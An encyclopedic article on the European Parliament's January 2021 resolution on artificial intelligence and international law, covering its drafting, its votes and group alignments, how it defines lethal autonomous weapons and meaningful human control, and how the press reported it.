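# The European Parliament's January 2021 resolution on artificial intelligence and international law: the vote and its reception

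## What the Parliament was voting on

On 20 January 2021, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence and international law by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, covers the use of AI in war, civil life and the exercise of state authority.

The Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union, and in January 2021 it had 705 members from 27 countries. Members sit in political groups, which bring together people from several countries who share an outlook and usually vote together. The three largest were the European People's Party (EPP, centre-right), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left) and Renew Europe (liberal). Identity and Democracy (ID) brought together nationalist and far-right parties. The other groups were the Greens/EFA, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the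 left-wing GUE/NGL, and some members belonged to no group. Committees do most of the drafting. A committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to write the text and steer it through the Parliament, and the other groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate over it.

In ordinary EU lawmaking, the Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council of national governments amend and adopt it. An own-initiative report needs no Commission proposal. A committee takes up a subject, drafts a motion and puts it to the full Parliament, whose President sends the resulting resolution to the Council and the Commission. The Commission then replies in writing. Parliament can use such a resolution to record the majority's position and ask other institutions to act, but not to outlaw a weapon or oblige a government to do anything. It has even less power over defence, because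 national governments decide the Union's foreign and security policy, usually by unanimous vote.

A "legislative" own-initiative report is stronger than an ordinary one because the EU treaties require the Commission to give its reasons if it declines the request for legislation. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* reported that two of the three AI reports the committee approved in autumn 2020 were legislative, including one that asked the Commission for a new legal framework on ethical principles. The report behind the January resolution was an ordinary own-initiative report. The official procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, classes it as an "Initiative" under Rule 54 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure.

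### The rapporteur and his three areas

Gilles Lebreton, the rapporteur, belonged to the French National Rally (RN) and sat with the ID group. *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces his statement from the day after the plenary vote, in which he described his purpose as recommending how to use AI in "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". His explanatory statement, printed with the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), is broader. He wrote that AI can endanger democratic principles and the rule of law and that Europeans should face this with open eyes, and he closed with Heidegger's warning against treating technology as neutral.

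Of the three areas, military uses get the most room, with half of the 96 paragraphs (3 to 50), while health gets three. On military uses, the committee wanted humans to keep meaningful control of AI systems at all times and an identifiable person to bear responsibility for each decision, and it asked the EU's foreign policy chief to open the way to worldwide arms control talks. In health, it wanted doctors to stay free to depart from an AI system's proposals, and it insisted on equal access to care and the protection of patients' data. In justice, it welcomed AI as a way to speed up proceedings but reserved judgments and final decisions for humans. It also asked for an explicit ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, for labels on deepfakes, and for the Commission to study a moratorium on facial recognition. Transport and private international law have their own short chapters.

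### Autonomous weapons and human control

Most of the later argument about the resolution was about two terms. One is lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which in the broad sense are weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Paragraph 27 of the Lebreton report uses the narrower definition that Parliament had used in 2018, which covers a weapon only if its "critical functions", choosing individual targets and attacking them, are not under meaningful human control.

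The resolution's requirements therefore depend on what "meaningful human control" means. Under paragraph 3, a human must be able to correct, halt or disable the system at any time, for instance when it behaves unexpectedly or when an outsider interferes with it. Under paragraph 26, the operator must also fully understand the situation, notice when circumstances change and be able to intervene in an attack or break it off, and the humans in charge must answer for every use of the system. An operator with three seconds to press a veto button may be able to halt the system, as paragraph 3 requires, without having time to understand the situation, as paragraph 26 requires.

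A drone that finds and strikes radar stations by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off, is a LAWS under the broad definition but arguably not under the narrow one, since a human can still stop it. A ban on LAWS in the narrow sense therefore covers only weapons that nobody properly controls, and the phrase "LAWS under human control" becomes a contradiction. The report mixes the two definitions. It defines LAWS by the absence of control, but paragraph 34 sets out when LAWS under strict human control are lawful.

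Like Parliament, Amnesty International defined the weapons by what they lack, taking "autonomous" to mean that a weapon selects targets and triggers an attack without effective or meaningful human control. Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, criticized the word "lethal" because police forces could fit less-lethal weapons to the same platforms. He suggested "autonomous weapons" as an umbrella term that covers both law enforcement and war.

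States have not settled the matter since. Their main forum is a UN group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the characteristics and definition of LAWS were still among the three main topics of the group's talks in 2024. SIPRI has also reported growing support for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and place limits on all others. That approach presupposes the broad definition, since the narrow one would leave little in the second tier. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) found no definition in any document that the EU's legislative bodies had adopted after July 2023, and used Parliament's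 2018 wording instead.

### What Parliament had already asked for

By January 2021 Parliament had taken a position on these weapons twice. In a 2014 resolution on armed drones, it called for a ban on developing, making or using "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that can carry out strikes without human intervention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots believed this was Parliament's first call for such a ban, and counted 90 per cent of the voting members in favour.

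The second resolution, of 12 September 2018, dealt only with autonomous weapons. The Greens/EFA group sponsored it, and it passed by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. Parliament asked governments to adopt a common EU position that "ensures meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems" (quoted in Conn (2018), *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). It also asked them to start international negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit LAWS.

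In 2014 Parliament objected to strikes without human intervention, and in 2018 it objected to strikes without meaningful human control. The later wording is vaguer but covers more, because a soldier who approves a machine's targets without understanding them intervenes but has little control. Lebreton's committee inherited the 2018 wording and cited it repeatedly.

### From referral to draft

Parliament announced the referral of the file to the Legal Affairs Committee on 16 January 2020 and named Foreign Affairs (AFET) as associated committee the same day. The procedure file does not explain why Legal Affairs led on a text half of which concerns military matters, but the report's title strongly suggests a reason. Parliament's rules make Legal Affairs responsible for the interpretation and application of international law in so far as the Union is affected, and the report's full title repeats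 that wording almost exactly. Foreign Affairs is responsible for defence and disarmament, which is why it became an associated committee. The lead and associated committees agree on who is competent for what, and the lead committee must accept without a vote any amendments on matters that belong to the associated committee alone.

Lebreton became rapporteur on 27 January 2020. Three weeks later the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which left out military uses. The committee later noted this omission in its recitals. Lebreton's working document of 29 April dealt mainly with the UN expert group's discussions and the legal questions around LAWS, according to *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*. At a committee debate on 16 June, several members asked him to cover state authority outside the military field as well, and he chose health and justice.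 Others wanted private international law, which he added briefly at the end.

The draft report followed on 14 July and already contained the core of what became paragraph 34. Lebreton proposed that LAWS are lawful only under control strict enough for a human to take over command at any time, and that states must ban systems without any human control. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee responded with 135 amendments, which the European Parliament's *Amendments* (2020) dates to 15 September. Some went into the report nearly unchanged. Two amendments reproduced in Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's records, became paragraphs 4 and 5, on respect for humanitarian law and on irregular warfare.

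### What Foreign Affairs contributed

Urmas Paet, an Estonian member of Renew, drafted the Foreign Affairs opinion. His committee adopted it on 6 July 2020 by 60 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, eight days before the date of Lebreton's draft. Legal Affairs then took over whole paragraphs with little or no change:

| Subject | Opinion | Lebreton report |
|---|---|---|
| Values that guide EU defence policy | § 1 | § 2 |
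| UN expert group on state conduct in cyberspace | § 4 | § 19 |
| Arms control regime and export rules for AI weapons | § 5 | § 20 |
| Minimum requirements for military AI | § 10 | § 30 |
| Operator's understanding of the situation and power to stop an attack | § 11 | § 26 |
| National reviews of the benefits of autonomous devices | § 12 | § 36 |
| Common EU position and a binding international instrument | § 15 | § 49 |
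| Supply chains and investment in European defence AI | § 16 | § 55 |
| Arms race outpacing common rules | § 17 | § 33 |
| Non-proliferation of LAWS | § 18 | § 50 |

Foreign Affairs therefore wrote much of the military chapter, including its most detailed request for a treaty. Legal Affairs left out Foreign Affairs' request for a European agency for artificial intelligence, whose mandate would have included military standards and cooperation with NATO. It also left out the bluntest sentence of the opinion, in which Foreign Affairs invited the developers of LAWS to stop all design, prototyping and production.

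The committee had already softened that sentence once. Parltrack lists 67 amendments to Paet's draft, one of which singled out Russia and the United States as the main developers and invited them to halt. The committee kept the appeal but dropped the names. Another amendment would have had the UN Security Council's members classify swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction, but only its call for effective non-proliferation rules survived. The most radical proposal came from Özlem Demirel, a German member of the left-wing group. Her amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Özlem DEMIREL related to 2020/2013(INI)*, would have turned a request for legal limits on military AI into a request to ban it, but it failed.

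The Foreign Affairs Committee's opinion has no counterpart to paragraph 34, on when LAWS are lawful, or to the later paragraphs that treat LAWS as weapons for states to regulate. Of these, paragraph 37 would confine their use to precise cases under published authorisation procedures, and paragraph 39 would put them on the Arms Trade Treaty's list. These differences do not show that the committee disagreed, because it voted before the draft was out, but they do mean that two committees wrote the military chapter with different concerns. The passage in paragraph 32 where Parliament recalls its position in favour of a prohibition, and regrets that no global convention deals expressly with these weapons, comes from a third committee, Civil Liberties, in its opinion of November 2020.

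### The committee vote

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the result, *Artificial Intelligence*, led with the point that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) would be lawful only under human control.

The roll call in the European Parliament's report shows that all seven EPP members who voted were in favour, as were Lebreton and his two ID colleagues, both ECR members and one member without a group. Renew split two against two and the Greens one against one. The only GUE/NGL member in the roll call, Emmanuel Maurel, voted against, as did the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky. Both were shadow rapporteurs for their groups. Five S&D members are on the attendance list, including their shadow rapporteur, Marcos Ros Sempere, but none is recorded as voting or abstaining, and no reason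 is on record.

The vote in Foreign Affairs five months earlier had gone quite differently. There, 14 of the 15 S&D members who voted backed Paet's opinion, as did every Green. Four of the six members from Lebreton's group, ID, abstained, including two from his own party. The centre-left had thus supported much of the military text when it came from a liberal, but withheld its votes once that text was part of a longer report under Lebreton's name. The reason may have been the change of author or the paragraphs he and his committee had added, but the committee papers do not show which. Legal Affairs tabled the report for the plenary on 4 January 2021, as A9-0001/2021.

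## How the resolution was adopted and who supported it

On 19 January 2021, Parliament voted on the disputed passages of the Lebreton report and on a single amendment. It voted on the text as a whole the next day. Members used the remote voting system that Parliament had introduced in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021) covers three days of voting without dating each vote, so the dates come from the minutes. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Minutes of the sitting of 19 January 2021* (2022) has an annex that records by name how each member voted in that day's roll-call votes, twelve of which concern the Lebreton report. The chair read out the outcome the same day, according to the European Parliament's *Announcement of voting results* (2021), so members knew which passages remained before they voted on the text as a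 whole.

The final ballot opened during a debate on the programme of the Portuguese Council presidency, which continued while members voted. The European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of Wednesday 20 January 2021* (2021) state that voting closed at 14.15 and that the results were to be announced at 19.00. The same ballot included final votes on eight other reports. Members could explain their votes in up to 400 written words, which the minutes describe as an exceptional allowance. They could also register corrections to their votes for about two weeks, but corrections do not change the announced result.

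Neither day's minutes list a debate on Lebreton's report, nor does Parltrack's record of the procedure, so no group spokesperson set out a position on it from the floor. On 19 January, members debated other reports from the same ballot: the one on the trans-European transport network and the three annual reports on foreign policy, defence and human rights. Lebreton spoke in the chamber on 20 January, but about the right to disconnect from work.

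### The contested passages

Under Parliament's rules, any political group, or members making up at least one-twentieth of the house, can request a separate vote on a whole paragraph or a split vote, which divides a paragraph so that members can accept some of its words and reject others. The results annex lists the groups that made such requests for most of the other reports that week, but for the Lebreton report it lists only "MEPs", so the requests cannot be attributed to any group.

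These were the closest votes, given as votes for, against and abstentions. Where members voted on part of a paragraph separately, the result for the rest of the paragraph is also given.

| Passage | What it does | Result | Rest of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 22, second part | Asks for independent audits and stress tests of AI systems | 386–253–54 | 668–2–23 |
| § 28, first part | Refers autonomous weapons to international talks, specifically the UN weapons convention | 396–257–39 | 571–71–51 |
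| § 33 | Deals with an arms race that outpaces common rules | 396–274–23 | not split |
| § 34, second part | Accepts LAWS only as a last resort and under strict human control | 360–314–19 | 664–8–19 |
| § 37 | Confines LAWS to precise cases, under published authorisation procedures | 362–301–30 | not split |
| § 50 | Deals with the non-proliferation of LAWS | 417–215–61 | not split |
| § 56, second part | Makes a moratorium on facial recognition depend on a prior assessment | 345–323–25 | 556–103–34 |
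| Amendment to § 72 | Rejected | 223–454–16 | not split |

Parliament rejected the only amendment and kept every passage, so it adopted the motion as the Legal Affairs Committee had tabled it. The results annex lists the amendment's number and result but not its wording. The amendment concerned paragraph 72, which comes after the military chapter, so nobody proposed new wording on weapons in plenary. Members who disliked that chapter could only vote to delete text from it.

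Only two members voted against the part of paragraph 22 that warns of the risks of relying solely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations, and that calls for human oversight, transparency and explainability. Members disagreed more about enforcement, and 253 voted against the request for regular audits by an independent authority, which would supervise high-risk AI used by state authorities or the military.

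A large majority accepted the part of paragraph 28 that says the EU can help its member states harmonise their approach to military AI. Far fewer members backed the preceding passage, which says that states should discuss and agree on autonomous weapons internationally, specifically within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That passage also notes that the international debate had so far failed to produce agreement and that the EU had only recently agreed to discuss what AI means for defence. Members who wanted a treaty from another forum had a reason to vote against the passage, as did members who wanted no new rules.

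The votes on LAWS are ambiguous in the same way. The disputed words in paragraph 34 accept these weapons under conditions, so a member could have rejected the words either because they thought no such weapon can be lawful or because they found the conditions too strict. Of Parliament's 705 members, 664 voted for the rest of the paragraph and at most 41 did not, so at least 273 of the 314 members who rejected the disputed words supported the rest.

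### The facial recognition wording

The closest vote was on 22 words in paragraph 56, which deals with facial recognition. The paragraph, addressed to the Commission, concerns a moratorium that would last until the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights and there are strict safeguards against misuse.

The disputed words invite the Commission "to assess the consequences of a moratorium" and make the next step conditional, "depending on the results of this assessment". Without them, the paragraph goes straight to the moratorium. If the Commission assessed the consequences and found the drawbacks too great, it could stop there and still have done what Parliament asked.

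Members who opposed these words but supported the rest of the paragraph were therefore voting for a more demanding text. The rest of paragraph 56 won 556 votes, so at most 149 of the 705 members did not support it. At least 174 of the 323 members who opposed the disputed words must then have voted for the rest, because they wanted the request for a moratorium without the study in front of it.

Parliament voted 345 to 323 to keep the words. If 12 of the 345 had voted against, Parliament would have removed them, and its request on facial recognition would have been considerably stronger. The vote is not evidence that the 323 opposed restrictions on the technology or that the 345 supported a moratorium.

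### Who voted for the resolution, and why

The results annex gives only the totals for the final vote. A breakdown by political group has to come from the separate roll-call annex of 20 January, which lists the members by name. The two largest groups, the EPP and the S&D, together held about 330 seats, so at least 30 or so of the 364 votes in favour came from outside them.

The December committee vote is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament voted. Only 20 members took part, and a group's few legal specialists may not vote as the group does in plenary.

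The members' reasons are even harder to establish. The minutes do not include their written explanations, which appear on their individual pages on Parliament's website, and there was no debate in which they could have explained their votes. The 274 members who voted against may have objected to the text's content, or they may have been unwilling to support a report by a member of the ID group.

The votes of 19 January offer some evidence that most opponents of the resolution were willing to vote for parts of a report by Lebreton, the ID rapporteur, when they agreed with them. The number of votes against individual passages ranged from 2 to 323; it would have stayed roughly level if members had simply opposed anything under his name. Of the 274 members who voted against the resolution on 20 January, at least 237 had voted the day before for the passage on human oversight in paragraph 22,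 since at most 37 members did not support it.

Members also opposed some text that Lebreton had not written. In plenary, 274 voted against paragraph 33 and 215 against paragraph 50, both of which came from Paet's Foreign Affairs opinion.

This evidence does not establish why members voted against the resolution as a whole. A member could have supported individual passages for their content but opposed the final text to deny the rapporteur a success. A member could equally have opposed it because it kept the conditions on LAWS or the weaker wording on facial recognition. The vote totals are consistent with both motives, so the members' own explanations would be needed to decide between them.

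While 314 members voted against the disputed words on LAWS and 323 against those on facial recognition, only 274 voted against the resolution as a whole. At least 40 members who had opposed the first passage, and at least 49 who had opposed the second, therefore voted for the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

### How large the majority was

The resolution needed only a simple majority, meaning more votes for than against, and it passed by a margin of 90. The 364 votes in favour were 53 per cent of the 690 votes cast, including abstentions, or 57 per cent excluding them. They also equalled slightly more than half of Parliament's 705 seats.

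By the standards of that day's ballot this was a divisive text. The European Parliament's results for seven of the nine reports in the ballot compare as follows, with each share calculated from all votes cast, abstentions included:

| Report | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-European transport network | 657 | 8 | 25 | 95% |
| European Year of Cultural Heritage | 644 | 18 | 27 | 93% |
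| Monitoring the application of EU law | 504 | 123 | 61 | 73% |
| Free movement of services | 462 | 120 | 108 | 67% |
| European Arrest Warrant | 444 | 139 | 106 | 64% |
| AI and international law (Lebreton) | 364 | 274 | 52 | 53% |
| Common foreign and security policy | 340 | 100 | 245 | 50% |

The foreign policy report won fewer votes in favour than the Lebreton report, mainly because 245 members abstained. The Lebreton report drew almost twice as many votes against as any other in the table. It also won 140 fewer votes in favour than the report on monitoring EU law, which came from the same committee, Legal Affairs.

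Parliament had been far more united on AI three months earlier. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI, drafted by the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions. Some 81 per cent voted in favour and 6 per cent against, compared with 53 and 40 per cent for the Lebreton report. The October resolution asked the Commission to propose legislation and dealt mostly with civil uses, but Parltrack's summary also includes a request for the Commission to host a working group on security and defence.

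The two resolutions had different rapporteurs, subjects and procedures, so the drop in support cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Autonomous weapons did not necessarily divide Parliament, since the 2018 resolution calling for their prohibition had passed by a wide margin. But the Parliament that adopted it sat before the 2019 elections, and the text was much shorter and did not cover courts, hospitals or facial recognition.

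The January 2021 resolution had about four supporters for every three opponents, and it would have failed if 46 of its supporters had voted against it. The defence publisher Janes described this support as "overwhelming", a word that would better suit the votes of 2018 and October 2020, when supporters outnumbered opponents by more than ten to one.

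## Whether the resolution calls for a ban on "killer robots"

In paragraph 29 of the resolution, Parliament called for a ban on "killer robots", but in paragraph 34 it accepted lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as a last resort, provided that humans keep strict control of them. It clearly wanted to ban weapons that no human controls. It is harder to tell whether it also wanted to ban weapons that choose their own targets while a human supervises.

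### The wording

The relevant passages are these:

- Paragraph 27: Parliament recalls its earlier demand for a common EU position against LAWS that can attack without meaningful human control, and for negotiations to prohibit them. It keeps the narrow 2018 definition of LAWS and adds that human operators must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action.
- Paragraph 29: Parliament insists that the EU needs a common strategy against LAWS and "a ban on so-called 'killer robots'", in the English wording that *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes.
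- Paragraph 31: Parliament demands that AI-based technology be unable to decide by itself on distinction, proportionality or precaution, the rules of humanitarian law that protect civilians in an attack.
- Paragraph 34: Parliament considers that LAWS should serve only as a last resort, and that they are lawful only under human control strict enough for a human to take back command at any time. It calls for a ban, without exception and in all circumstances, on systems wholly removed from human control and oversight.
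- Paragraphs 37 to 40: Parliament sets further conditions for LAWS. Besides authorisation procedures and a place on the Arms Trade Treaty's list, it wants them to comply with the UN weapons convention's rule against excessive injury. It also wants a ban on making them look human.
- Paragraph 41: Parliament welcomes an agreement to keep European Defence Fund money away from lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over targeting.

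Paragraph 34 would ban systems nicknamed "human off the loop" in English, a phrase that even the Polish version, the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), leaves untranslated. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot complete an attack without that person. With a human "on the loop", the machine does most of the work while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "off the loop", or "out of the loop", the machine can complete an attack without anyone's involvement.

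### The contradiction step by step

The difficulty comes from four premises that cannot all be true:

1. LAWS are weapon systems without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets (paragraph 27).
2. LAWS are lawful only under strict human control, which allows a human to take back command at any time (paragraph 34).
3. A weapon under strict human control is also under meaningful human control.
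4. The conditions for using LAWS in paragraphs 34 and 37 apply to at least some weapons.

If the first three premises hold, no LAWS can be lawful, because a weapon that met the condition in paragraph 34 would no longer be a LAWS. Paragraph 34 would then permit nothing, and the fourth premise would be false. A reader who wants to keep the fourth premise can give up the first and read "LAWS" in the broad sense. Some LAWS in that sense have a human supervisor, and paragraph 34 would permit them as a last resort.

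One could also reject the third premise. A supervisor who can retake command of a weapon may have no say in which target it picks, and so have strict control without meaningful control over targeting. Control does come in degrees, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body separate from the EU, lists "significant control, effective control or appropriate levels of human judgement". But the resolution would still contradict itself, because paragraph 34 would permit weapons to select targets while paragraph 27 requires humans to make every such decision.

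In paragraph 3, Parliament treats the power to stop a system as meaningful human control, which supports the third premise. In Bulgarian, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021) omits "meaningful" from that paragraph and calls only for "human control".

### How the drafting produced it

Lebreton's draft was more consistent. Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* shows that he had defined LAWS as "weapons capable of identifying a target and deciding to attack it without human intervention". A weapon with that capability can still have a human supervisor, so it made sense to call LAWS lawful only when a human could take over.

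Ros Sempere, the shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats, proposed replacing this definition with the one Parliament had used in 2018. He also proposed the sentence on "killer robots" that became paragraph 29. The adopted text includes both. He wanted to delete the conditions that became paragraphs 37 and 38, but the committee kept them, so the text combines his definition with rules that Lebreton had written for a different one.

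Ros Sempere's version of paragraph 34 had the same flaw. He would have replaced "are lawful" with "can be authorized", but he still allowed LAWS under strict human control, which his own definition made impossible. Neither his amendment nor Lebreton's draft of the paragraph mentions a last resort. The committee must have added those words between September, when members tabled their amendments, and its vote in December.

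The committee moved further from the draft on funding. Lebreton had recalled that the European Defence Fund finances innovative military research "even when they concern LAWS", and Ros Sempere proposed deleting that passage. In the adopted text, Parliament opposes funding for LAWS without meaningful human control.

### The case for each reading

On the strict reading, Parliament wanted to ban all LAWS. This reading starts from paragraph 27, the only place where the resolution defines them. In paragraph 32 Parliament recalls its support for prohibiting LAWS, and paragraph 34 itself ends with a ban that allows no exceptions. The "last resort" clause would then be left over from drafting and have no practical effect, which is plausible in a text assembled from the proposals of several groups and committees.

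The permissive reading assumes that Parliament meant its conditions to have an effect. A state does not need authorisation procedures for a weapon that is always illegal, and listing such a weapon in a treaty that regulates the arms trade would serve little purpose. In the explanatory statement printed with the report, Lebreton wrote that LAWS needed specific principles because they were especially dangerous, and he did not mention a ban. Parliament also referred, in paragraphs 27 and 41, to LAWS "without meaningful human control", and the last four words would be redundant if all LAWS lacked such control.

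Even paragraph 29 can fit the permissive reading. Parliament asks there for a strategy against LAWS but a ban on "killer robots", which could mean the uncontrolled weapons in paragraph 34. Ros Sempere may have intended this distinction, because he proposed both the ban and allowing states to authorise LAWS under strict control. But the resolution does not define "killer robots", and in 2018 Parliament's press office used the phrase to mean LAWS.

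The resolution's definitions support the strict reading. Paragraph 1 defines "autonomous" as a description of how an AI system works, without mentioning human control, but paragraph 27 deals specifically with these weapons. The permissive reading fits the rest of the military chapter and its drafting history better. Both readings include a ban on weapons wholly outside human control, so it is accurate to report that Parliament wanted such a ban. The text does not clearly support the broader claim that Parliament wanted to ban every weapon that picks its own targets.

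*Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) describes the "last resort" clause as a loophole. A state can use a weapon as a last resort only if it has already developed it, and what counts as a last resort is open to interpretation in each case. Kakko's example is Russia's "dead hand", a Soviet-built system meant to launch nuclear weapons when nobody is left to give the order. An autonomous weapon with a similar function would need a switch between controlled and uncontrolled use, so accepting it would mean accepting that human control is sometimes unnecessary.

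The objection about development is sound, but the "dead hand" example does not fit the resolution. Kakko quoted Parliament's official summary, which leaves out the end of paragraph 34, where Parliament rules out uncontrolled systems in all circumstances, even as a last resort. Under that paragraph, a state in extreme danger could use an autonomous weapon only under supervision.

### Three weapons

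The two definitions lead to different results for only one of these three weapons:

| Weapon | Narrow definition (no meaningful human control) | Broad definition (can select and attack by itself) |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Not a LAWS; general rules apply | Not a LAWS; general rules apply |
| Loitering munition that picks targets while a supervisor can abort | Banned if the power to abort is not meaningful control; otherwise not a LAWS | Lawful as a last resort if the supervisor can take back command |
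| Weapon that picks and attacks targets after losing its communications link | Banned | Banned |

The pilot of a remotely controlled drone chooses the target and fires, so a human performs both critical functions. The drone must still meet the resolution's general requirements, such as respect for humanitarian law. Whether the drone is a LAWS is less certain if software proposes the targets and the pilot only approves them. Kakko describes an operator who sees suggestions on a screen and presses yes or no. People tend to trust machines, and an operator with no reason to doubt this one will keep approving its suggestions. Human control is then not meaningful, and the drone could be a LAWS under the narrow definition even though a person triggers every strike.

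A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Kakko names Israel's Harpy and Turkey's Kargu among existing weapons with many autonomous functions. Under the broad definition, a munition that picks its own targets is a LAWS, so the conditions in paragraphs 34 and 37 apply. The supervisor must be able to take back command at any time, and an abort button may not be enough for that in the last seconds of a dive.

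Under the narrow definition, the same munition could face stricter or looser rules, depending on what counts as meaningful control. If a human must choose the target, as paragraph 27 suggests, the munition is a LAWS and Parliament wants it banned. If the power to halt it is enough, as paragraph 3 suggests, it is not a LAWS, and the last-resort rule, the published authorisation procedures and the proposed export listing do not apply to it. A definition that campaigners against autonomous weapons might prefer could thus leave a supervised munition with fewer restrictions than Lebreton's definition would.

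A supervisor who loses the communications link to a weapon can no longer intervene. A 2021 UN report, which the European Student Think Tank quotes, described weapons that could attack without "requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". If such a weapon then selects its own target, nobody controls that choice or can take back command, so it fails under both definitions. A manufacturer could argue that the commander kept some control by setting the search area and time limit, so the weapon was not "wholly" removed from human control. That argument might avoid the ban at the end of paragraph 34, but the weapon would still fail the condition that a human can take over at any time. A munition that broke off its attack when the link failed would be easier to defend.

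### Two press releases about the same text

Parliament's press office presented the text in two ways. Its December 2020 release on the committee vote emphasized the conditions in paragraph 34, including use only as a last resort, and did not mention "killer robots" or a ban on autonomous weapons.

The European Parliament's January release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a different impression, although the plenary had not changed the committee's text. One headline point was "EU strategy prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems needed", which is stronger than the wording of paragraph 29, a strategy "against" LAWS. The release repeated the call for a ban on "killer robots" and the demand for human control, but left out the last-resort wording. It also covered health, justice, social scoring and deepfakes, and gave the result of the vote without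 comment. PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels website, reprinted it in 2021.

The European Parliament's official summary is more complete. It covers the ban, human control, the last resort, the civil provisions and the vote, but omits the absolute ban in paragraph 34.

Lebreton did not mention a ban in his statement quoted in the January release. He said that AI must only assist decisions or actions and must never relieve humans of their responsibility, in justice and health as well as in the military.

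### How others reported it

Coverage of the committee vote followed the December release. Janes reported both the last-resort condition and the ban on weapons with humans out of the loop. Digital Watch's *European Parliament committee adopts guidelines for military and non-military use of AI* also mentioned the last-resort condition.

After the plenary vote, Tigner wrote in the Janes article *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* that Parliament wanted LAWS prohibited and "killer robots" banned, but did not mention the resolution's last-resort provision. The article also quotes the passage in paragraph 40 against making LAWS look human, so Tigner had not relied on the press release alone. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, opened with the ban and then covered most of the civil provisions.

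Both articles quote a sentence from the press release as if it came from the report. Under that sentence, a human must always make the decision to take lethal action "using an autonomous weapon system". Paragraph 27 refers more broadly to weapon systems with a certain degree of autonomy, including those that are only partly autonomous.

The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* followed the structure of the military chapter most closely. It reported both the last-resort provision and a prohibition on LAWS "without meaningful human control", and did not use the phrase "killer robots". Its headline was less accurate, since only Parliament had acted and Parliament's guidelines are not binding.

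The legal commentary *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quoted the "killer robots" passage and the demand for human control, but misattributed the resolution to the Legal Affairs Committee and misdated it to January 2020. In *EP Input on AI*, Wahl (2021) wrote for readers interested in criminal law and focused on courts, policing and facial recognition. He reported the requirement of human control but did not mention a weapons ban.

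| Account of the plenary text | Weapons ban | Human control | "Last resort" | Civil provisions | Vote figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, European Parliament | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Official summary, European Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lebreton's statement in the release | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tigner | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Silicon Republic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
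| The Defense Post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wahl | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

These accounts are all in English and too few to represent the press as a whole. None described the majority as narrow, and Tigner's Janes article called it "overwhelming".

### Where the "killer robots" label came from

The phrase "killer robots" was familiar long before the vote. The European Student Think Tank traces the global debate to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Parliament's press office used the phrase in a September 2018 release, which Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reproduced under the headline "European Parliament speaks out against 'killer robots'". Two years later Ros Sempere put it into his amendment. It passed from paragraph 29 into the January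 press release and several of the articles, so the journalists were repeating Parliament's own words.

"Killer robots" is a fair short name for weapons that kill without human control, but it is less helpful for judging which weapons Parliament had in mind. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, the summary of the 2018 text, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) range from "missiles capable of selective targeting", which few readers would call robots, to learning machines that decide whom to attack.

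The label can also make existing technology sound remote. Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told Parliament in 2018 that the subject might look like "some distant future" or science fiction but was neither (Psaledakis, 2018). Human Rights Watch regarded armed drones as precursors of autonomous weapons. It named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as moving closer to autonomous weapons.

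In 2021 coverage, the label "killer robots" drew attention to the most popular demand in the military chapter rather than the most disputed one. Members had been closely divided over the conditions for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in paragraph 34, but a reader who saw only the call for a ban would not have known those conditions existed.

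## How the Commission, campaigners and later texts responded

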